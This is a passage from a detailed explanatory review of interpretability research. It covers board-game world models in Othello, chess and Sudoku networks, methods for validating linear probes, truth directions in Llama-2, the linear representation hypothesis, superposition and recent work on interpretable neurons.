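| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0% | 70.2% |

The board was most accurate at layer 6 of the smaller network and layer 12 of the larger one. The larger network took twice as many layers to compute a slightly better board, although one might have expected it to finish the board by layer 6 and use the remaining layers to choose a good move.

The skill column concerns the players' ratings, which are neither on the board nor in the network's input text. Weak and strong players make different moves, so an estimate of their skill helps with prediction. Karvonen first trained a probe to estimate White's rating between turns 25 and 35. It was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a network with random weights. That was hard to interpret because most players in the data have similar ratings. He then used the probe only to distinguish players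 rated below 1550 from those above 2050, which gave the figures in the table. An untrained network still gives most of the accuracy, so the evidence for a learned estimate of skill is the extra 20 percentage points or so.

A further test supports the idea that the network infers the players' skill. When a game began with 20 random moves, the probe classified the players as weak 99.4% of the time, and the larger network's win rate fell from about 70% to 17%, apparently because it continued the game in the style of weak players. Adding a direction for high skill to its activations raised the win rate to 43%.

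Other chess networks give less clear results. For *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks, using every combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Half were explicitly rewarded during training for making the board readable by a linear probe. A program then played White against each network, always choosing the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely. It forced an illegal move more than 97% of the time against each of the 12 networks trained on random games, and all 24 made at least one illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that in most of these networks the decoded board plays no causal role in the next move. However, they read the board from the last layer, while in Karvonen's networks the decoded board is most accurate well before that layer.

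A network can represent a board differently from the way people see it. In Othello and chess, probes find separate information for every square. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on Sudoku organises the position by the groups of cells that the rules constrain, instead of cell by cell. This makes sense because a digit may appear only once in each row, column and box. A probe for single cells, the obvious choice after Othello, would therefore have tested for the wrong structure.

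### One network, several rule books

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the original experiment to seven language models. Chawla, Hall and Lovato cite this work in *MetaOthello* (2026) as evidence that the finding holds across architectures and training methods. But the Othello network had to learn only one game, while real text mixes many sources that follow different rules. They therefore trained transformers of the same size on ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and three variants.

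- NoMidFlip has the same starting position and the same test for legal moves, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. If Black traps four white discs, the middle two stay white.
- DelFlank starts from a more spread-out position. A player may move next to any disc of their own colour, and trapped discs disappear from the board.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled, so the symbol for C4 might stand for H7.

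Some networks learned one game from 20 million transcripts. Others learned two games from 20 million transcripts of each, and nothing in the input indicated which game a transcript came from.

The number of legal moves differs from game to game, so simple error rates would be hard to compare. Chawla and colleagues instead scored each network by how much of the distance between random guessing and perfect prediction it had covered:

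α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

P is the true set of probabilities for the next move, Q is the network's prediction, and U gives every move the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. Suppose two of the 65 moves (64 squares and a pass) are legal and equally likely, and the network gives each a probability of 49%. Then D(P‖Q) is ln(0.5/0.49) ≈ 0.02, D(P‖U) is ln(65/2) ≈ 3.48, and α is about 0.994. All the networks scored above 0.98, and those trained on two games were only slightly worse than those trained on one.

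Linear probes could read the board in every game. Chawla and colleagues also tested whether a network that had learned two games kept a separate board for each. They compared the directions the probes had found for each game using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the similarity was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For Classic and DelFlank it was only 0.67, but editing one game's board with the other game's probe still worked almost as well as using the matching probe.

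For Classic and Iago the similarity was 0.03, no better than chance. This could mean that the network had learned two unrelated boards, or the same board twice in different orientations. The best possible rotation raised the similarity to 0.98. But rotations in 512 dimensions are flexible enough to bring even random directions up to 0.68, so the researchers also ran a harder test. They gave the network ordinary Othello games, rotated its activations partway through, and let the remaining layers finish. The same rotation, applied at any of the first seven layers, made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, α was −2.9, far worse than guessing.

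This is some of the best evidence that the network's representation of the board does not depend on particular symbols. The two games share their rules but give every symbol a different meaning, so patterns in which symbols follow which would not carry over. But the result depends on the network having seen millions of games in both notations.

Some transcripts are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. For these, the network represents most squares the same way for both games, but uses separate representations for squares where the games are likely to disagree. By the last layer, a square's probability of disagreement accounted for 95% of the variation in how much its two representations differed. From layer 5 onwards, a probe could also estimate which game a transcript came from with about 90% accuracy. Much of this signal comes from the MLP in layer 4, which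 responds mainly to squares where the two games' rules conflict. The signal then passes through one attention head and the MLP in layer 5. Pushing all three parts towards NoMidFlip reduced Classic's share of the probability on moves legal in only one of the games from 48% to 1%.

The results were different for Classic and DelFlank. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 were still legal under Classic rules after ten moves, so a longer transcript that fits both games almost certainly comes from Classic. On such transcripts, a probe at layer 5 read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network can represent the DelFlank board, since probes read it accurately in normal DelFlank games, but it largely stops doing so when that board is unlikely to be useful.

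Chawla and colleagues tested only one network size and trained each network once. They also never mixed more than two games or used unequal shares of each game.

### From board games to everything else

Board games are unusually favourable to this kind of finding. The moves completely determine the board, and in the random Othello games little besides the board helps predict the next move. Text about the world leaves most things out, and many of its regularities have nothing to do with the facts it describes. Human games are slightly less favourable than random ones. The best probe of a network trained on about 112,000 expert Othello games got 9.4% of squares wrong, compared with 0.4% for a network trained on 16 million human chess games. Messy human data therefore doesn't by itself prevent a network from learning the board, but these results don't show how much data a less orderly subject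 would need.

Researchers could also compute the correct board for any transcript and had a complete list of its squares. Even so, the first linear probes failed because they classified each piece as black or white, while the network encoded whether it belonged to the player about to move or the opponent. Nobody has such a list for the situations that ordinary text describes, so a failed probe on a language model is weaker evidence against a world model than a failed probe in Othello.

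The board that a network learns may also be of little use outside the game. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers took networks that almost always played legal Othello moves, trained them further on small sets of games with randomly generated outputs, and checked how they extended these outputs to new games. A network that relied on the board to decide which games are alike should treat two transcripts the same if they lead to the same position. The networks did not use the board this way on the new tasks.

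## When does a successful probe show that the network worked something out?

In the network trained on random Othello games, a linear probe correctly classified up to 99.6% of squares as mine, yours or empty. A high score doesn't always mean that the network worked out the answer. A probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned to do that work. The answer may also be obvious from the input, so that the network only had to pass it on. If a probe scores almost as well on a network with random weights, training contributed little. Researchers developed most of the checks for these problems while studying grammar in language models, a few years before the Othello experiments.

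### Giving the probe a meaningless task

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, using 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

Hewitt and Liang invented a control task to measure how much a probe could learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as a past-tense verb wherever it appeared. ELMo, the network they probed, cannot have learned these tags, because they did not exist when it was trained. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word from its vector and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

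| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe learned almost all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors contain anything beyond the identity of each word. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, was the most popular precaution at the time, but it did not reliably help.

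Choosing a more selective probe can also mean accepting lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. A simple probe got 89.0% right and a neural one 92.3%, but the neural probe did even better on the control task, at 93.0%. Using only the selective probe would mean losing about three points of accuracy, even if they reflect something that ELMo encodes in a complicated way. The first Othello experiments had the same problem, since only nonlinear probes could recover the board when its pieces were labelled black and white.

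Others have objected to the control task itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, which is a large part of knowing a language. They add that the task is unlike real language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but the task gives it only one random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its method uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on the control task and so appeared unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

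A control task also has to test for the shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the control tasks therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

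### Measuring the effort a probe needs

A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary tags may be as accurate as one that finds a simple pattern, but it needs more weights or more examples to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Suppose Alice has a network's activations and the correct labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, or one bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 bits when it is 0.99. Without a probe, sending each of 45 equally likely tags would take log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.

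Bob does not have the probe at the start, so the message has to cover the cost of the probe as well. Alice can send its weights, using only as much precision as each weight needs. Or she can send the labels in blocks. She sends the first 0.1% of them without any probe, both train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to send the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels:

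length = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(next block | probe trained on the earlier blocks)

*t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block and *K* is the number of possible labels. If the relation between the activations and the labels is simple, the probe learns it from the first few blocks, and the rest of the message takes few bits.

Description length can correct a misleading accuracy score. On ELMo's word vectors before any processing of context, a neural probe predicted random tags more accurately than real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%). But sending the random tags along with the probe's weights took 267 kilobits, compared with 163 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs and found that the random tags had higher accuracy in eight of them but never a shorter description length.

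A description length means little unless you compare it with another, because it grows with the number of labels. The two ways of sending the probe can also disagree. Voita and Titov tested both on deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. A message that included the probe's weights took 56.8 kilobits for ELMo's second layer, slightly more than the 54.3 for a version of ELMo with random weights, which suggests that training had made the task harder. Sending the labels in blocks suggested the opposite, since it took 55 kilobits for the trained ELMo and 65 for the random one.

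### Nothing in the activations that was not in the input

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another by their mutual information, written I. Processing can lose information but never add any. If S is a sentence, R is the network's representation of it and T is a property such as the parts of speech, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

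BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences, so its vectors contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. A perfect probe would therefore show how far a sentence determines its grammar, which is a fact about language, and would show nothing about BERT. On this view there is also no reason to prefer simple probes. If the aim is to measure information, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, even if the probe "learned the task" itself.

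"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context, in eleven languages. By its estimates, BERT contained more information about parts of speech in only five languages, and more about grammatical relations between words in all eleven, though by at most 12%. In several languages, BERT seemed to contain less information about parts of speech than fastText. This is impossible in theory, so the estimates must partly reflect how well a probe can learn from limited data.

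The inequality holds for Othello, where no network's activations can contain more information about the board than the list of moves does. But the board still has to be computed from the moves. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the readable version, but only someone who can break the code can use it. The paper proposes measuring usable information, meaning what a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. Computation can increase usable information in this sense, even though it cannot create new information.

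This seems to be an acceptable answer to the objection, and Pimentel and colleagues had themselves urged researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. It also brings probing close to the definition of a learned world model given earlier, which requires that no equally simple function of the raw input produces the same description.

Hewitt and colleagues also introduced conditional probing, a different way to compare a layer with a baseline. Suppose a layer stored only information that can't be determined from the word alone, such as that "love" is a verb in a particular sentence. A probe on that layer would do worse than a probe on the plain word vectors, although the layer contains exactly what the word vectors lack. Conditional probing avoids this problem. It gives one probe both the baseline and the layer, gives another the baseline alone, and subtracts the second score from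 the first. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the words themselves faded.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical tests that some succeeded by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a check against similar mistakes with neural networks. Researchers make, say, 100 copies of a network with random weights, run the same analysis on each, and count how many score at least as well as the trained network:

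*p* = (1 + number of such copies) / (100 + 1)

If no copy does as well, *p* is about 0.01, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

In a test on film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a review was positive or negative better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because a word's own vector holds a lot of it and much of that remains after passing through random layers. Researchers can randomise all the weights to test whether training mattered at all, or keep the trained word vectors and randomise the rest to test whether the later layers add anything to them.

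Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. Selectivity differed much more, at 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

A network can learn something in training even if a probe scores about the same on it as on an untrained network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested a network that designs molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so it had learned something that the probe could not detect.

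Other methods have the same weakness. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activations into many features, each rarely active, and software rates how well a short description fits each feature. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), the ratings for trained and randomised language models were much closer to each other than to those for a control meant to score at chance. The evidence from the Othello network is much stronger, because the nonlinear probes made far more errors when its weights were random.

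### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A random network shows what survives untrained processing. It doesn't show how much of the answer a simple method could get from the input directly. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that a method can reach from a stated set of simple facts about the input. The ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input, and the gap between them is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

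(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A negative result means that the simple facts predict the answer better than the probe does.

The ceiling matters because the data may not contain the full answer. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, which required them to infer how much the true effect varied from study to study. When the data changed, a probe's score for a quantity that depends on this variation fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data revealed less, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so its lower score doesn't show that the network represented the quantity less well.

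In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg used facts about the moves that involve no flipping. The fullest set includes whether anyone has played on a square, which player did, and how long ago. In effect this is the board as it would look if discs never changed colour, and it is enough to classify 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty. Garg's linear probe for the same labels got 74% right:

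(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

The linear probe's 74% is no evidence that the network computes flips, even though guessing achieves only 46%. With the relative encoding (mine, yours or empty), a linear probe reached 0.99 against a floor of 0.81. Garg reports that it recovered 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, although the rounded figures give about 95%.

The next table shows how the result depends on what the floor may use. Each row adds facts to the one above.

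| Facts used for the floor | Floor for black and white | Linear probe, black and white | Nonlinear probe, black and white | Linear probe, mine and yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the square, number of the move | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Recent moves and distance from the last one | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Who played on the square, and when | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white appears to achieve a third of the possible improvement over the first baseline, but none over the last. The result for "mine" and "yours" is much more convincing because it hardly changes with the choice of baseline.

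The 0.80 floor comes from a more flexible method than a linear probe, so the comparison is not quite even. When Garg used linear methods on both sides, the floor fell to 0.76 and the result rose to −0.07, which still shows no sign of flips. Conditional probing also showed no sign of them, since adding the activations to the facts about placement did not improve the prediction. The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low, because Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square. The original nonlinear probe got 98.3% of squares right, which would be about 90% of the headroom above the same floor.

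### True and false statements

Garg also applied the method to language models, where no set of rules determines the probed properties. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction in the activations of Llama-2 models that separates true statements from false ones. One of their probes subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

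A probe for truth might detect something that only tends to accompany truth, such as how probable the text is. For statements that a city is in a certain country, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability the largest model gave the text. With "not" added, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark therefore tested whether probes trained on some kinds of statement worked on others.

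Garg's baseline for this work is a classifier that sees only the words and letter sequences in a statement. On comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", it was right 97–99% of the time when trained and tested on the same kind of comparison, so a probe's success there is little evidence that the network worked out the answer. The classifier was far less accurate on kinds of statements it had not been trained on. The table compares its accuracy with that of the published probes on two sizes of Llama-2, where guessing would score 0.50.

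| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the probes recover between 92% and 98% of the headroom. The result in the second row is especially hard to explain unless the probe detects something like truth. A probe that detected closely associated words would fail there, because adding "not" makes a statement false when its words match.

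In the last two rows, predictions based on wording are less accurate than guessing because the cues reverse. A large number at the start suggests that a "larger than" statement is true but that a "smaller than" statement is false. Garg does not calculate headroom in such cases. The probes also did badly in three of these four tests, so a probe trained on one kind of statement can also pick up a cue that reverses. The evidence for a truth direction comes mainly from probes trained on both statements and their opposites.

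*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a direction that separates true statements from false ones can arise in a one-layer transformer. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, telling true from false helps the network predict what follows.

### A chatbot's picture of its user

The same method gave a much less favourable result for Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama-2 chat model, and the probes were right 94–98% of the time. Accuracy generally rose from layer to layer, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the text of the conversation.

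Language models wrote the conversations by playing users with a given attribute, and were instructed to make the conversation reflect it. Garg found that a classifier that only counted words and letter sequences identified the attributes with 92–98% accuracy. The gender probe reached 94%, against the classifier's 92%, and the education probe reached 96%, against 97%. All four probes were within the classifier's margin of error. Probes were more accurate in deeper layers, so the attributes become easier to read there, but even the best layer did no better than the classifier.

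The best method for the floor was linear in every case, so on this data these attributes fail the condition for a learned world model. The model might still represent its users. Chen and colleagues changed its answers by altering its activations, which is a separate kind of evidence, and conversations that don't make the user's attributes obvious would test the probes more fairly. Some of the cues are specific to the language model that wrote the conversations. When the wording classifier was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2, its accuracy fell to 76–90%.

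The formula becomes unreliable when floors are this high. The headroom for education is about 0.03, so a probe one point below the floor scores −0.24. Garg compares the raw accuracies instead.

### Choosing what to count as simple

Nobody can calculate the actual ceiling for language models, because whether a statement is true depends on facts outside it. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only make a successful probe look worse. The floors may be too low, since a better method might predict more from the same wording, and that would make the probe look better. The resulting percentages are therefore approximate. Garg recommends choosing the baseline before seeing the probe's score, and reporting several baselines when no single one is obviously right.

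Researchers have to judge what a baseline should include, because no calculation can settle it. A baseline that could replay an Othello game would set the floor at 1, and no network could score above that, however well it represented the board. Garg's floor accounts only for where discs are placed, because flipping is the part of the game that a network would have to work out. A floor that also estimated flips by rules of thumb would fall between these two and lower the 92% by an amount that nobody has measured.

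## What does it mean for a representation to be linear?

A weighted sum of the Othello network's activations shows almost perfectly whose disc is on each square, so researchers call its representation of the board linear. Many suspect that networks store most of what they represent this way, as directions in the space of activations. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

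When researchers call a representation linear, they may be making any of three claims:

- **Reading:** a weighted sum of the activations gives the property.
- **Changing:** adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations changes the property and leaves other properties alone.
- **Use:** the network's own later layers read the property with a weighted sum.

Lee, Canby and colleagues complain that papers often confuse whether a property can be read from the activations with whether the network uses it. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that tell legal Othello moves from illegal ones, but left it to future work to test whether pushing the activations along these directions would make the network play illegal moves. Their result therefore shows only that legality can be read. Successfully changing the network's behavior this way wouldn't establish the third claim either. It would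 show that later layers depend on the property, but they might process it in a more complicated way than a weighted sum.

### Kings and queens

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) works out how reading and changing are related at the last layer of a language model. There the model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary. A word's score before softmax is the dot product λ·γ, which is the sum of products described earlier.

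Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For gender, the pairs include king and queen, and man and woman. The concept has a linear representation if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all the other differences point in one direction, *g*, though some may be longer than others. Suppose the next word must be either "king" or "queen". The formula for softmax then gives

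log [*p*(queen) / *p*(king)] = λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = *a* (λ·*g*),

where *a* is a positive number that depends on the length of the difference. The direction *g*, which comes from pairs of words, therefore also works as a linear probe on the text.

To change the concept, we can add a vector *h* to λ. This raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by *a*(*h*·*g*). It also changes the log odds of "King" over "king" by *h*·(γ(King) − γ(king)), which is zero if *h* is at right angles to the direction for capital letters. Park and colleagues require *h* to leave the log odds unchanged for every concept that can vary independently of gender. As a result, *h* usually differs from *g*. If the directions for gender and capital letters aren't at right angles, adding *g* would also change the log odds of "King" over "king".

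They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". As they added more of the gender vector, "queen" became the most likely and "king" dropped out of the top five. They tried 27 concepts, including verb forms and translations between languages. The differences between paired words lined up much better than differences between random words for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. A direction taken from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones.

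Angles between directions are harder to interpret. If every γ is stretched along some axis and every λ is squeezed along it to match, all the predictions stay the same, so training does not fix the angles. Park and colleagues therefore propose measuring them with a causal inner product, under which independent concepts are at right angles and *g* and *h* coincide. Most of the concepts they tested were nearly at right angles, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles too. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the geometric patterns found in this line of work appear practically everywhere, even where they should not.

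A more serious limitation is that the theorems apply only to the last layer. There, the model only has to take dot products and apply softmax, so the claim about use is true by construction. In earlier layers, attention and MLPs still have to process the vector. According to Lee, Canby and colleagues, experiments usually find the clearest linear representations around the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

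### Why the Othello board looked nonlinear

The first linear probes failed on the Othello network because they were trained to classify discs as black or white instead of "mine" or "yours". Suppose the network stores two numbers, each along its own direction. The first, *m*, is +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second, *t*, is +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then given by the product *mt*, which is +1 for black and −1 for white.

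| Player to move | Disc is | *m* | *t* | *m* × *t* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Mine | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

A linear probe for colour would need a score *am* + *bt* + *c* that is positive in both black rows and negative in both white rows. The scores in the black rows are *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, which add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. The scores in the white rows, −*a* + *b* + *c* and *a* − *b* + *c*, also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative. No values of *a*, *b* and *c* can satisfy both conditions.

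A small nonlinear probe can compute the colour. It takes two weighted sums, *m* + *t* and −*m* − *t*, sets any negative result to zero, adds the two and subtracts 1. This gives +1 in the black rows and −1 in the white ones. The original nonlinear probes could therefore have been multiplying two quantities that the network stored linearly. If the turn is fixed, colour is either *m* or −*m*, so a linear probe is enough.

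Both studies used the same network, and only the labels differed. A claim that the network represents "the board" linearly is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the board is described. Lee, Canby and colleagues want researchers to name the model, layer, property and data in every such claim.

### Tracing where a reading comes from

Linear representations also let researchers calculate exactly how much each component of a network contributes to a probe's reading. The residual stream is the sum of everything the components have added to it. Applying a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum, to each addition and summing the results gives the same reading as applying it to the whole stream. In the earlier example, the probe subtracts the second number from the first, so it reads 3 from the vector (4, 1). If one component added (3, 1) and another added (1, 0), they contributed 2 and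 1 to that reading.

| Component | What it adds | Its share of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Input token | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Attention | (4, 0) | 4 |
| MLP | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Total | (4, 1) | 3 |

The positive reading here comes from attention, and the MLP slightly reduces it. A product like *m* × *t* can't be split this way, because if one component supplies *m* and another supplies *t*, neither contributes a separate amount to the result.

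Nanda and colleagues used this property to find out how the Othello network identifies empty squares. They calculated from the weights what a first-layer attention head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a move such as A4, then compared this vector with the probe's direction for "A4 is empty". The two point in nearly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 over the 60 playable squares, so the network in effect represents "empty" as "not yet played".

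### More features than dimensions

Two numbers can represent two features without interference, one per axis, but they can also represent more than two. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains this with two neurons that represent five concepts, including dog, apple, heart and eye. We could space the five directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and read each concept with a dot product.

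| Concept | Direction | Reading when only "dog" is active | Reading when "dog" and "heart" are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Apple | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Heart | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Eye | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Tree | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

If only one concept is active, its reading is clearly the highest. If "dog" and "heart" are active together, their vectors add up to one that points towards "apple", so the network would read the wrong concept. The scheme works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. It is much more practical in large networks, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more directions almost at right angles to each other than it has dimensions.

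Superposition complicates all three claims about linearity. Other active features add noise to a probe's reading, and adding a vector for one feature slightly changes the readings of neighbouring features. Any single number in the network might also be involved in many unrelated features.

### What individual neurons do

For several years, superposition was the standard explanation for why individual neurons were hard to understand. A neuron here is a unit in the middle of an MLP that computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Because of such cases, many researchers stopped analyzing individual neurons and trained sparse autoencoders to separate the features.

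Work from 2026 suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a model's computations takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. It estimated that roughly 90% of these units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and another 7% or so have two related functions. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

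Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have spread from one thing to a related one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also revisited a well-known case in which an image model seemed to hide a car feature among neurons for dogs, and found that no later neuron uses that combination. The objection is that a pattern someone could decode is not a hidden feature if nothing in the network decodes it.

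The essay is informal, and its 90% figure depends on how strictly one defines "one job". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests in a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In a different Qwen model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of what a neuron does were enough to tell passages that made it fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They concede that some neurons have unrelated jobs.

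*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Inputs that look unrelated can also lead a neuron to add the same concept. One neuron adds "John" both when a text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. *Part 2* reports that the neurons' vectors can steer a model's behaviour about as well as directions that researchers find by training.

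*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token if their error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction by a large model may therefore involve a great many neurons, even if each one is easy to describe.

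These findings weaken the case for superposition among neurons, but not in the residual stream. A language model usually has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the vectors the neurons add to it can't all be orthogonal. Neurons are useful for studying world models mainly because the network's training fixes their directions, whereas a probe's direction depends partly on the labels a researcher chose, as the first Othello probes showed.

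### Circles and onions

Some properties can't be represented by a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for features that need at least two dimensions. They excluded combinations of simpler features by requiring each feature to be irreducible, meaning that no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never apply at the same time. For example, a location could be two separate features, because latitude and longitude can vary independently. Dog breeds could also be separate features, because only one applies at a time.

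In both models, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and so do the months. If Monday is day 0, day *k* is at the point

(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7)).

This arrangement puts Sunday next to Monday, which a straight line could not do without separating two other neighbouring days.

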